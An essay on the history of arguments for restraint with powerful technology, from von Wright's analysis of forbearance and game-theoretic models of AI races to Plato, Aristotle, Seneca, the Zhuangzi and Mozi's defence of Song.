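# Restraint in the Face of Powerful Technology: A History of the Idea from Plato to Advanced AI

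## What restraint means when the power is technological

Restraint is choosing not to use a power one has or could acquire, or choosing to delay using it. Applied to technology, the idea is that people who can build or use something powerful should sometimes decide not to, or decide to wait. People have argued this about weapons, factory machinery, gene editing and artificial intelligence. Others have answered that holding back is futile or cowardly, or that it hands the technology to somebody worse. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as restraint.

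In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) defines the closely related idea of forbearing. An agent forbears to do a thing on a given occasion if and only if he can do it and does not. Nobody forbears to change the weather, because nobody can change it. Von Wright then describes three progressively stronger senses of the word, each adding a condition to the last: the agent knows that he can do the thing, he decides against it, and he feels tempted to do it. The ordinary English word for the strongest sense is "abstain". Restraint requires the decision but not the temptation, since a chemist with no wish to make poison can still turn down an order for it.

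Restraint needs a slightly more careful definition when it concerns powers that one could acquire but does not yet have. Von Wright separates doing from trying with the example of a man on the bank of a river that is in fact too wide for him to swim across. Since he cannot cross, he cannot forbear to cross, but he can forbear to try. Decisions about unproven technology are often similar, because engineers can refrain from trying to build a device even when nobody knows whether it will work.

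Timidity can look like restraint from the outside. Two surgeons decline the same new operation, one because she judges that the patient would probably die, the other because he dreads the blame if it goes wrong. Better odds for the patient would change her mind but might not change his. Restraint also differs from being prevented by someone else. On von Wright's account, hindering an agent means making an act impossible for him on some occasion although he still knows how to do it, which leaves him nothing to decide. A legal ban usually leaves the act possible and attaches a penalty. A company that obeys only to escape the fine is therefore complying, while one that asked for the ban, or would keep to it without inspections, is restraining itself by means of law.

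Critics of restraint can also draw on von Wright. Forbearances have consequences just as acts do, and he finds no difference in principle between the two. If he is right, someone who withholds a medicine cannot claim that nobody caused patients to go without it.

### Five points at which to hold back

Suppose a chemist who runs a garden shop suspects that two common products, mixed in the right proportion, would make a weedkiller many times stronger than anything on sale. She can show restraint in inquiry by never finding out whether she is right. If she works out on paper that the mixture would work, she can still decline to build it by not brewing a batch. If she brews one, she can show restraint in publication by keeping the recipe to herself. If she shares the recipe, she can still decline to deploy the product by not selling it in her shop. Once it is on sale, she and each of her customers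 can still show restraint in use by choosing not to apply it on a given occasion.

The order is not fixed (many recipes appear in print before anyone tries them), but it matters where on the list someone holds back. At the start, one person may be able to stop the mixture by herself, though she has to decide knowing very little about the harm or good it would do. By the end everyone knows much more, but restraint depends on hundreds of strangers who have weeds to kill.

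Other people's choices can also take the decision away. Von Wright considers someone who has so far forborne to open a window when another person opens it. The first person can then no longer forbear, and can only stop the other person or let it happen. In the same way, if the shop across the road starts selling the mixture, the chemist can no longer keep the village free of it by doing nothing, but can only keep it out of her own shop.

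At any of the five points she may hold back for a time or for good. A moratorium is a halt meant to end when stated conditions are met. For example, she might hold off selling the product until a year of water samples from the stream comes back clean. Relinquishment means giving up the line of work indefinitely. Delay makes sense if she expects waiting to bring something useful, such as a test, an antidote or a law. Relinquishment requires the much stronger belief that nothing likely to turn up would make the product worth having. A moratorium can become relinquishment without anyone having argued for it if its conditions are vague or nobody is working to meet them.

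### Appetite, other people and nature

The chemist might be restraining her own appetite for money or for the pleasure of discovery. She might be restraining her power over other people, since families downstream drink the water and never agreed to let her decide what is in it. Or she might be restraining her power over nature, meaning the soil, the insects and the weeds, even if no human being is ever harmed.

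Restraining one's desires is different from restraining one's use of technology. An engineer with simple tastes can flood a valley for the public good, and a glutton may harm only himself. Aristotle confined temperance to bodily pleasures, so an argument for moderate desires is not by itself an argument for limits on machines. Power over nature, however, tends to bring power over people, as when whoever dams a river also decides how much water reaches the farmers downstream.

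### From persons to firms and states

Shopkeepers can have virtues, but philosophers disagree about whether a chemical company or a government can. The answer affects how long anyone should expect corporate restraint to last.

One difficulty is that a group can act well without the right motive. Cordell (2017), in *Group Virtues*, discusses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's example of a debating society whose members are all prejudiced, but in directions that happen to cancel out. The society is neutral, but no member cares about neutrality, so Fricker considers the result an accident rather than a virtue. By the same reasoning, an industry in which rival ambitions happen to block a dangerous product would not have the virtue of restraint. Fricker's example of a real group virtue is a night watch whose members jointly commit to vigilance, each guarding one side. Cordell replies that this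 vigilance still consists only of each guard's commitment as a guard, with no additional virtue belonging to the team.

Baddorf and McKay (2024), in *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, take the opposite view. They doubt that organisations have minds, but think an organisation can still have a virtue if it has a fairly stable and broad disposition that plays the same role as the individual trait and is directed at the same things. For example, an official policy on danger can have the same content as a person's belief about danger. They also allow that some virtues may involve things that organisations lack. Temperance seems a plausible example, at least in Aristotle's sense, because it concerns bodily pleasures and a company has no body.

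If Cordell is right, a firm's restraint lasts as long as enough people in the right posts hold to it, so a few resignations could end it. On Baddorf and McKay's view, restraint could outlast the people who began it. Peter French, quoted in Konzelmann Ziv (2012), goes further and suggests that corporations will probably prove more dependable in their ethical behaviour than human beings. That is a lot to hope for, but it fits a rival to von Wright's definition of refraining. On this rival definition, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one refrains from doing something when one's own actions keep one from doing it. A firm with ten thousand engineers, for example, stays out of a line of research only if someone keeps them from pursuing it.

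Promises are a second difficulty. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, opens its discussion of constitutions with a passage in which Spinoza compares law-abiding kings to Ulysses. But Elster came to distrust the comparison, including his own earlier use of it. He argues in *Ulises revisitado* that treating collectives as large individuals can badly mislead, because in politics people mostly bind others. If 51 per cent of an assembly pass a rule that only 67 per cent can undo, the majority has bound the minority and perhaps its successors. Societies also have less outside help in binding themselves. A person can have a bank lock up an inheritance for a year, whereas a state has only a few international bodies with powers of enforcement. Elster still accepts some cases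 as real self-binding, such as when Hungary's constituent assembly created a court in 1989 and 1990 that could strike down parliament's laws.

Restraint with technology can also impose losses on people other than those who choose it. Someone who gives up drink bears the loss himself, but directors who shelve a product give up their shareholders' money, and a government that forgoes a weapon makes its citizens' safety depend on how other governments act.

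### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of that last predicament. In both, two parties choose at the same time, and each would prefer both holding back to both going ahead.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. The chemist and the rival shop across the road are in this position. If only one sells the mixture, it wins customers from the other. If both sell it, neither gains customers and the stream is harmed. The numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for the chemist and then for the rival.

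| | Rival holds back | Rival sells |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Chemist sells | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the chemist gets 4 by selling and 3 by holding back. If the rival sells, she gets 1 by selling and 0 by holding back. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, her expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 1 from selling, so selling is better by one point however much she trusts the rival. The rival reasons in the same way, so both sell and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs.

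The stag hunt changes one ranking: joint restraint now beats going ahead alone. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The encyclopedia gives these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| One hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| One hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter should go for the stag if he expects the other to, and for the hare if he does not. Hunting the stag together and each hunting hare are both stable outcomes, but both hunters do better with the stag. The shops would be in the same position if the mixture were so foul that one shop's sales would ruin the water both owners drink. Neither owner would want to be the only seller, but each would sell if they expected the other to, because the water would be ruined anyway.

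Trust does matter in the stag hunt. Hunting stag is worth 4*p*, where *p* is the chance that the hunter's partner also hunts stag, and hunting hare is worth 3, so he needs to be more than 75 per cent sure of his partner. If he has no information and so assumes even odds, he should hunt hare. Cooperation is harder in larger parties. If four hunters must all cooperate, and each is 90 per cent sure of each of the others independently, the chance that all three others cooperate is about 73 per cent, just below the 75 per cent needed.

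Going first also has different effects in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one shop publicly withdraws the product, its rival does better by selling, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3. In the stag hunt, the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, again for 4 instead of 3, so unilateral restraint can lead to collective restraint if the other side can see it. This requires both parties to have stag-hunt preferences. If one would go ahead even if the other held back, and the other knows this, the more cautious party will expect it to go ahead and will do the same.

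Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about which game describes AI development. Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They reason that if the technology is as decisive as the racers suppose, racing for it raises the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the system and of damage to liberal democracy. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a moratorium serves a state's own interest under some conditions. Whether those conditions hold now is a separate question. Much therefore depends on how dangerous each party believes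 the technology would be in its own hands.

### The objection from technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, so that what can be built will be built. If it is true, restraint may affect who builds a technology and when, but it cannot prevent the technology from being built.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a strong version of technological determinism on behalf of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. They argue that inventions depend on earlier inventions, in a structure that people discover rather than design. As evidence, they cite repeated cases of inventors independently arriving at the same thing. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham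 Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations with no contact also developed writing, metallurgy and bureaucracy.

This is good evidence that if one inventor keeps an invention secret, someone else will usually invent it. It is weaker evidence about what happens when everyone able to build something declines to, because an idea that many people saw and nobody pursued leaves no rival patents. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) points to a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many at the time thought them inevitable.

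Barnett and colleagues answer the obvious counterexamples. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, and that human cloning, feasible for only about a generation, would take decades or longer to give anyone an edge. These points are reasonable, but they limit the thesis to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They also make it harder to test, since a defender can always say that an abandoned technology's advantage was too small or too slow. The essay also grants that bans can delay a technology, so its thesis does not rule out moratoria. To show that delay is a mistake, Barnett and colleagues need a separate argument, that full automation would be a very good thing. Drago's reply, *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and maintains that people can still advance some technologies ahead of others.

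Another version of the thesis does not assume that technology has an inner logic. The political scientist Allan Dafoe told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that technology only opens the door, and military and economic competition forces people through it. One group adopts a new tool and gains by it, and the rest must follow or lose their resources to that group. This is the stronger version, and it is a claim about payoffs. It holds wherever rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, it holds only while rivals expect each other not to cooperate. Belief in determinism can then help make itself true, because a hunter who is sure his partner will go after the hare has good reason to go after it first.

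## Greek, Roman and Chinese arguments on power and tools

Ancient writers on restraint mostly wrote about kings and appetites rather than inventions. The stories about stolen fire, a machine for drawing water and a set of siege ladders are about technology, but the arguments about tyrants, an invisible thief, gluttony and an emperor's mercy are about power or desire in general. Anyone who applies those arguments to technology has to show that they still hold.

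### Skill without justice

In Plato's *Protagoras*, written in the early fourth century BC, the sophist Protagoras, a paid teacher of civic virtue, tells a story about how people acquired technology. The gods told two brothers, Prometheus and Epimetheus, to equip the animals, and Epimetheus did the work alone. He gave speed to weak animals, wings or burrows to small ones and many young to prey, so that no species would die out. But he had nothing left for human beings, who were naked, barefoot and unarmed, so Prometheus stole fire and skill in the crafts for them from Hephaestus and Athena. He could not steal civic wisdom, because Zeus kept it in a guarded citadel.

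With their new skills people made houses, clothes, shoes and food, but they lived apart, and wild animals killed them. They gathered in cities for safety, but wronged one another so badly that they scattered and began to die again. Zeus, afraid that the species would disappear, sent Hermes to give them respect (*aidos*, which also means shame) and right (*dike*, or justice). Hermes asked whether to distribute these like the crafts, where one doctor serves many patients. Zeus told him to give everyone a share, since cities cannot form if only a few people have respect and right, and ordered death for anyone incapable of them.

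Nobody in the story proposes giving back the fire. The crafts feed and house people, and the trouble starts when people with no sense of justice live close together. The myth therefore supports restraint in using tools, not giving them up. It also implies that restraint has to be far more widespread than skill, because a town can rely on one good doctor but needs many honest citizens to stay peaceful. That requirement becomes harder to meet as tools get stronger, since a town that can put up with a few thieves may not survive a few arsonists. Zeus seems to expect that some people will fail to show restraint, since he sets the death penalty for them.

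Protagoras tells the story to win an argument with Socrates, who has just doubted that anyone can teach virtue. According to *Cheaters Win When They Make the Rules*, a scholarly article on the speech, he uses the myth to give political wisdom a divine origin and to say that all people share it. He then uses it to explain why the Athenians take advice on craftsmanship only from experts but let anybody speak on civic questions. A myth cannot prove that ordinary citizens judge well, but the division of labour is a serious proposal. If it were applied to a dangerous tool, experts would say how to build the tool and everyone would have a voice in whether to use it.

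Plato was less sure that people have the knowledge this requires. In his *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates and others try to define temperance (*sophrosyne*), the Greek virtue of self-command and moderation. Critias, an Athenian aristocrat, defines it as knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates describes a dream in which such temperance governs everything. Nobody can pass himself off as a pilot, doctor, general or even a prophet without the skill. People are healthier, safer at sea and in war, and better supplied with shoes and clothes. Socrates grants all of this, then asks whether these people would be happy.

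Critias thinks living by knowledge must be enough for happiness, so Socrates asks what the knowledge is about. Critias rules out shoemaking and working in brass, wool or wood. Socrates then imagines a man who knows everything past, present and future, and asks which part of his knowledge makes him happy. Critias rejects draughts and arithmetic, finds knowledge of health more likely, and settles on knowledge of good and evil. Socrates replies that without that knowledge, medicine would still heal and pilots would still prevent drownings, but people could not count on any of it to do them good.

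A pilot who knows the limits of his skill will refuse to sail into a storm he cannot handle, but his skill gives him no reason to refuse an easy voyage that takes soldiers to a massacre. Perfect expertise can therefore lead people to avoid tasks they would fail at without leading them to refuse harmful ones they can do. The speakers in Plato's *Charmides* never identify anyone with the knowledge to judge which tasks are good, and they end the dialogue still unable to define temperance.

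Pilots appear again in Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's translation, 1925). Socrates describes a pilot who brings a family and its goods safely from Egypt for a couple of drachmas, then walks modestly along the quay because he cannot tell which passengers he has benefited by keeping them from drowning. Socrates also makes the harsh claim that a vicious man is no better off alive. He adds that engineers sometimes save whole cities, but suggests that the noble and the good may be something other than saving and being saved. The pilot declines to boast but does not turn away passengers of bad character, so the passage is a better argument for modesty about technical success than for withholding technical skill.

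### What tyrants lack

The rest of *Gorgias* that bears on restraint is about power in general. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, says that orators are as powerful as despots, because they can have anyone they like killed, exiled or stripped of property. Socrates answers, in Plato's most surprising claim about power, that orators and despots have the least power in their cities. His argument runs as follows:

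1. Power is good for the person who has it. Polus insists on this.
2. People who act for the sake of a result want the result and not the act. A patient wants health, not the medicine, and a merchant wants wealth, not the dangerous voyage.
3. A despot kills or exiles people because he thinks he will be better off for it.
4. If he is in fact worse off, he has done what he thought fit but has not got what he wanted.
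5. Doing what one thinks fit without understanding is therefore no good to the person who does it, and so, by the first step, it is not great power.

If this is right, restraint sometimes requires no sacrifice. A chemist who could poison the village stream gives up no power by leaving it alone, as long as poisoning it would have been bad for her.

Socrates then imagines hiding a dagger under his arm in a crowded market and announcing that he has acquired a despot's power, since anybody he chooses will die on the spot. Polus, he says, would reply that in that case everyone has great power, because anyone could also set fire to houses, the Athenian arsenals or the warships. Polus agrees that this ability to destroy is not what he means by power. When Socrates asks why not, Polus answers that the man with the dagger would be punished.

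One weak point in the argument is the word "want". A man who drinks poison thinking it is wine does, in one ordinary sense, want to drink what is in the cup. Likewise, a despot wants his enemy dead, even if he would not want this if he knew the consequences. Socrates has shown at most that power without understanding may be useless to its owner, but such power is no less dangerous to everyone else.

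Socrates also needs to show that injustice harms the person who commits it. Otherwise, a clever despot could kill for profit and still be powerful by Socrates' own standard. Polus answers with the example of Archelaus, who became king of Macedonia by murdering his uncle and cousin and drowning his seven-year-old brother in a well, and who seemed happy. Socrates gets Polus to admit that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, and that whatever is more shameful must be either more painful or more evil. Since wrongdoers do not suffer more pain than their victims, Socrates concludes that doing wrong is the greater evil. But an act can be shameful because of what it does to other people, and Polus never asks whom the evil is supposed to harm.

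Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, is a tougher opponent. He thinks the wise and manly should rule and should have more than their subjects. In Plato's account, Socrates asks whether such people must also rule their own pleasures and desires, and Callicles answers that the temperate are simpletons. He says the right way to live is to let one's desires grow as large as possible and have the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. Most people cannot do this, he argues, so they praise temperance to hide their impotence. He thinks nothing could be more shameful for someone born to a throne, or able to seize one, than to let the crowd's opinion rule him. When Socrates mentions the view that people who need nothing are happy, Callicles replies that in that case "stones and corpses would be extremely happy".

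Callicles is partly right. If forbearing from an act requires the ability to do it, as von Wright held, the weak deserve no credit for not becoming tyrants. We also have good reason to be suspicious when a party losing a race calls for everyone to slow down. But the motive behind advice does not determine whether it is good, since peace may be better even when an unarmed man praises it out of fear.

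Socrates replies that a person with unlimited desires is like someone pouring water into leaky jars, who can never stop. He later argues that an orderly soul is temperate and therefore good, and that a temperate person does what is fitting towards gods and men. When he invites objections, Callicles says only "Proceed, good sir", without clearly agreeing. Socrates also says that a person needs "a certain power or art" to avoid doing wrong. On this view, wishing for restraint is not enough, because it is an ability that people have to acquire.

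### The ring of Gyges

Polus objected to the dagger because the killer would be caught. In Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930), Plato's brother Glaucon removes the risk of being caught. He does not believe the case he makes, but he wants to hear Socrates refute the best version of it.

Glaucon begins with a theory of where justice comes from. People would most like to do wrong with impunity, and would least like to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. After experiencing both, they find that they lose more as victims than they gain as wrongdoers, so they agree to leave one another alone. Justice is a compromise that people accept because they are too weak to do better. This ranking of outcomes resembles that of a prisoner's dilemma. Glaucon adds that anyone with the strength to do wrong safely would be mad to make such an agreement. Mutual fear can therefore sustain restraint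 between rough equals, but it gives no reason for restraint to someone powerful enough to do wrong safely.

To test this, Glaucon tells of a shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of Gyges. After a storm and an earthquake, the ground opens, and the shepherd climbs down and finds a hollow bronze horse. Inside is a corpse wearing a gold ring, which he takes. Later, at a meeting of the king's shepherds, he happens to turn the setting of the ring towards his palm and becomes invisible. After testing the ring several times, he arranges to go to the palace as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

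Glaucon imagines two rings of invisibility, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He says both men would behave the same way, because nobody is just enough to leave other people's property alone when he could take anything from the market, enter any house and kill or free anyone he pleased. If somebody did refrain, others would praise him in public, for fear of being wronged themselves, but privately think him a fool.

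Glaucon's argument is about impunity, although the ring is a device and the shepherd tests it as an engineer might. A forged identity or a corrupt police force would illustrate the point equally well. His claim that nobody would refrain from injustice is also a prediction about human behaviour, which a story cannot establish.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates to compare a perfectly unjust man whom everyone thinks just with a just man whom everyone thinks unjust, and who dies under torture. Socrates takes most of the dialogue to answer. He argues that justice is the good order of the soul, in which reason governs and the appetites obey, so that a tyrant with every outward advantage is a slave to his own desires. In Book 10 he concludes that justice is the best thing for the soul, which ought to act justly with or without Gyges' ring of invisibility.

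Socrates' argument can guide a person who has the ring, but it doesn't help the neighbours predict what that person will do. Socrates could be entirely right about the soul even if Glaucon was right that most people would use the ring unjustly. The neighbours would then be wise to work on making thieves visible, even if they also tried to improve people's character.

### Aristotle on temperance and continence

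Aristotle defines temperance too narrowly for it to be the obvious virtue for a person with too much power. *Of temperance*, a chapter of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, treats it as moderation in pleasure but excludes most pleasures. Aristotle sets aside those of the mind, including gratified ambition and the love of learning. People who waste their days on gossip are called babblers, not profligates. He also excludes the pleasures of looking at paintings and listening to music, and most pleasures of smell. This leaves touch and taste, and taste counts for little because what gluttons enjoy is the feeling of food going down, as with one he mentions who wished for a throat longer than a crane's.

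Within that range, a temperate person does not have to give up pleasure. Aristotle says such a person moderately desires pleasures that are good for his health, and others if they do not harm it, go against what is noble or exceed his means. At the end of the third book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle argues that appetites grow if nobody checks them, so they should follow reason as a child follows a tutor.

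Continence (*enkrateia*) is different. A continent person has strong and bad appetites and refuses to follow them, whereas a temperate person does not have them. In the seventh book Aristotle sets both beside two ways of failing:

| | What the person desires | What the person judges | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | Moderate pleasures | Rightly | Acts well |
| Continent | Excessive or bad pleasures | Rightly | Acts well, against desire |
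| Incontinent | Excessive or bad pleasures | Rightly | Acts badly, against judgement |
| Self-indulgent | Excessive pleasures, sometimes only mildly | That he should always pursue the present pleasure | Acts badly, by choice |

Socrates denied that incontinence exists, arguing that nobody acts against what he knows to be best. Aristotle says that this plainly contradicts the facts, and he explains incontinence by distinguishing between having knowledge and using it. Someone overcome by passion is like a man who is asleep or drunk. He may recite the right reasons without acting on them, as a drunk may recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. The ability to argue for restraint is therefore poor evidence that a person will show it.

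Resisting a desire is not always good either, because a trait that keeps someone from acting on a good desire is bad. Standing by every opinion one has formed is also bad, because some are false. Aristotle's example is Neoptolemus, who in a play by Sophocles agrees to deceive a sick man and then cannot bring himself to go on lying. He deserves praise for abandoning his resolution. By the same reasoning, someone who keeps to a moratorium after the reasons for it no longer apply is only being stubborn.

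Aristotle calls people who go too far in pursuing victory, honour or wealth incontinent only with a qualification, "in respect of honour" or "in respect of gain", because they merely resemble people who are incontinent in the strict sense. He says bodily pleasures are necessary, whereas victory, honour and wealth are worth choosing for themselves. Loving them is therefore a fault only when it is excessive, and that fault is different from gluttony. He does not list power, but the desire for it belongs much more naturally with victory and honour than with food and sex. Temperance in this strict sense therefore does not restrain it, and a general who lives on bread and water can be temperate even if he burns his neighbours' cities.

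Aristotle's account of temperance does not cover the general's conduct, but Aristotle can criticise the general in other ways, above all through his account of justice, which condemns taking more than one's share. A modern writer who recommends temperance about technology is therefore stretching Aristotle's term or drawing on a later tradition. Thomas Aquinas, for example, attached clemency and the control of curiosity to temperance in the thirteenth century.

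### Seneca on clemency

In *On Clemency*, the Roman philosopher Seneca wrote about a ruler whom nobody could stop. He addressed the work in about AD 55 to his pupil Nero, who had become emperor at sixteen. It opens with a speech for Nero to make to himself, in which he reflects that thousands of men would draw their swords at his signal, and that he decides which peoples to destroy, move or set free.

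Seneca gives several definitions of clemency, because a single one might miss something. It is "a restraining of the mind from vengeance" in someone able to take revenge, the gentleness of a powerful person in setting a weaker person's punishment, or a tendency towards mildness in punishing. He thinks the definition closest to the truth is self-restraint that waives part of a deserved punishment, though he expects the objection that no virtue gives anyone less than his due.

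The first two definitions require power, which gives Seneca an answer of sorts to Callicles. He finds self-command most admirable in a ruler who could act on his anger without consequences for himself and whom nobody would dare to interrupt. Such a ruler reflects that anyone can break the law to kill a man, but only he can break it to save one. Seneca also agrees with Socrates that the ability to destroy is nothing to be proud of, since "to be powerful only for mischief is the power of a pestilence".

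For Seneca, clemency is a judgement that the milder course is the more just one. The emperor Augustus was mild in old age, but only after the slaughter at Actium and Perusia, and Seneca refuses to call it clemency when someone is tired of cruelty. He also excludes pity, because it responds to a criminal's tears and ignores the crime, whereas a wise man helps people with a calm mind. Nor does a wise man pardon, if pardoning means letting someone off a punishment that one ought to inflict. Seneca admits that the distinction between clemency and pardon is largely a dispute about words, but it protects restraint from the charge of neglecting one's duty.

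Most of Seneca's arguments appeal to the ruler's own interest. When Augustus learned that Lucius Cinna was plotting to kill him, his wife Livia pointed out that punishing conspirators had never stopped new ones from appearing. She advised him to try the opposite, as doctors do when the usual remedy fails. Augustus lectured Cinna for more than two hours, spared him and made him consul, and according to Seneca nobody plotted against him again. Executions, by contrast, create enemies among the relatives and friends of the dead. A ruler also has reason to hold back early, while it is easier to change course, because once he has been cruel he needs new crimes to protect himself from the consequences of the old ones.

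Clemency fills part of the gap that Aristotle's temperance leaves. It applies to power over other people, and it restrains anger and the wish to inspire terror, which have little to do with touch or taste. But it concerns how a ruler punishes, not whether he should have so much power. Seneca comes nearer to that question when he discusses bees. He believed that a hive had a king and that nature had given the king no sting, which would make clemency unnecessary. He wished that human anger, too, would break along with its weapon.

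Nero had power and had been advised to use it with restraint, but he had his mother killed in 59 and ordered Seneca to kill himself in 65. His case shows how little subjects can rely on restraint that depends only on the ruler's character, though one emperor does not prove Glaucon right about everybody.

### The gardener and the well-sweep

The most famous ancient refusal of a machine comes from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist collection from about the fourth to the second century BC. Its twelfth chapter, *Heaven and Earth* (available with an English translation from the Chinese Text Project), opens by ranking skill under practical affairs, affairs under duty, duty under virtue, virtue under the Dao (the Way, or natural course of things) and the Dao under Heaven.

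Later in the chapter Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, sees an old man watering his field. As Krajewska's *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* quotes the story, the old man has dug a tunnel down to the water in a well and carries the water out in a jug, working hard for a meagre result. In Legge's version, in *Text of Confucianism Part 01* (a collection that also includes Daoist texts), Zigong tells him about a wooden lever, heavy at the back and light at the front, that can water a hundred plots in a day with very little effort. The device is a well-sweep, or shadoof.

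The gardener looks angry, then laughs. He says his teacher told him that machines are bound to lead to machine affairs, and machine affairs to a machine heart. A machine heart spoils a person's simplicity. Without simplicity the spirit becomes restless, and the Dao does not stay with a restless spirit. He says he knows about the well-sweep but would be ashamed to use it.

The gardener fears that the device will harm his own mind, not that it will drain the well or put labourers out of work. The word *ji* can mean both a mechanism, such as a crossbow trigger, and scheming, so a machine heart is a mind that is always calculating how to get more for less. Zigong has such a mind and believes he learned it from Confucius. After the meeting, he tells his companions that he had understood the sage's way to be getting the greatest result for the least effort, but is no longer sure.

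The gardener offers no evidence for any step in his reasoning except his teacher's word. His own practice also weakens his argument, since he uses a jug, which is a tool, and a tunnel to the well, which is a clever device. He might reply that these do not tempt him to calculate, but then the real problem is the temptation rather than the machine, and somebody with a steadier mind could use a well-sweep safely.

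Confucius says something close to this when Zigong gets home. He says the gardener pretends to practise the arts of Hundun, the primal chaos before things had separate forms. In his view, the gardener knows one thing but not a second, and looks after what is inside him while neglecting what is outside. A truly simple person could live in the ordinary world and keep his nature whole, and Zigong would have had good reason to be astonished at him. On this reading, the gardener's refusal is a kind of display. The reading also fits the ranking at the start of the chapter, where skill is legitimate as long as it serves something higher.

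However, the Chinese term for pretence can also mean borrowing, which would make Confucius's remark about the gardener less of a reproach. He finishes by asking what he and Zigong could know about the arts of Hundun, which sounds like either a dismissal or an admission of ignorance. The *Zhuangzi* often uses Confucius as a character and sometimes makes fun of him. Readers who quote only the gardener's speech, as a plain case against machines, leave out Confucius's response, which makes the story harder to interpret.

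### Contentment and ritual

Chapter 80 of the *Daodejing*, the other great Daoist classic, applies a similar idea to a whole country. It describes a small state with few people, who have tools that do the work of ten or a hundred men but do not use them. Nobody rides in their boats and carriages or displays their armour and weapons. They keep records with knotted cords instead of writing. They enjoy their food, clothes, homes and customs, and although they can hear the cocks and dogs of the next state, they grow old and die without going there.

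The tools still exist, so this is restraint in use rather than a failure to invent. It also resembles temperance more than continence, because contented people do not have to fight the wish to travel. But the chapter is advice to a ruler on bringing this condition about. The people are restraining themselves only if they could take the boats out when they liked; otherwise they are living under someone else's restraint. The arrangement also needs peaceful neighbours. Stored weapons give a state some protection, but perhaps not much against neighbours who have been training with theirs.

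In the *Analects*, the record of his sayings, Confucius himself gives a different account of restraint, one unrelated to machines. In passage 12.1 his favourite disciple, Yan Hui, asks about humaneness (*ren*). Confucius answers that it means restraining oneself and returning to ritual, the shared forms of proper conduct, and that if a person managed this for a single day, the whole world would turn to humaneness. Humaneness, he adds, depends on oneself and not on others. When Yan Hui asks for details, Confucius tells him not to look at, listen to, say or do anything contrary to ritual.

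The gardener relies on his own sense of shame, while Confucius gives Yan Hui a standard that others can see him keep. This makes restraint easier to teach and imitate, which may be why Confucius expects one person's example to spread so far. But a new invention is likely to arrive before any ritual for it exists. The contemporary philosopher Shannon Vallor combines Confucian, Aristotelian and Buddhist ideas to propose habits of character for such cases.

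### Mozi and the siege ladders

The *Mozi*, the writings of a school that opposed aggressive war, contains a story in which restraint depends on engineering. The craftsman Gongshu Ban has built "cloud ladders", machines for scaling city walls, and the large state of Chu plans to use them against the small state of Song. Mozi, the school's founder, walks for ten days and ten nights to the capital of Chu to prevent the attack.

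Mozi first offers Gongshu Ban gold to murder someone. Gongshu Ban is offended and says his principles forbid killing people. Mozi asks what Song has done wrong, and points out that a man who will not kill one person is about to help kill many. Gongshu Ban concedes the argument but says he has already promised the king. Mozi then asks the king what he would think of someone who owned a fine carriage and wanted to steal his neighbour's broken one. The king says such a person must have a mania for stealing. He sees the point about Song but still means to attack, because the ladders are ready.

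Gongshu Ban and the king have now agreed that the war is wrong, but neither has changed his plans. Mozi takes off his belt, lays it down as a city wall and uses small pieces of wood as equipment. Gongshu Ban attacks nine times with nine different devices, and Mozi drives him back each time. Gongshu Ban runs out of ways to attack while Mozi still has defences left. Gongshu Ban then says he knows how to beat Mozi but will not say how, and Mozi replies that he knows the method too but will not name it either. When the king asks what they mean, Mozi explains that Gongshu Ban is thinking of having him killed, but that killing him would not help because three hundred of his disciples are already on the walls of Song with his equipment. The king calls off the attack.

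The king held back only in a thin sense, since he could still have marched but the attack would probably have failed. His character seems not to have changed much. Glaucon had said that the strong have no reason to keep an agreement with the weak, and Mozi's response was to alter the payoffs by making the weak harder to attack. The contest with the belt was essential because defences that the king did not know about would not have deterred him. Spreading the skill among three hundred people was also essential, since otherwise one murder would have removed the defence.

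The method works only where defence can beat attack without ruining the defender, and where the people who know how to defend are willing to help whoever is threatened. Knowledge of defence is also hard to separate from knowledge of attack, since Mozi could not have stopped nine kinds of assault without understanding how each one worked. His school did not object to technical skill as such. In another chapter, Gongshu Ban makes a wooden bird that flies for three days, and Mozi tells him it is worth less than the linchpin of a cart, which a carpenter cuts in a moment and which holds up a heavy load. Mozi calls work skilful if it benefits people and clumsy if it does not.

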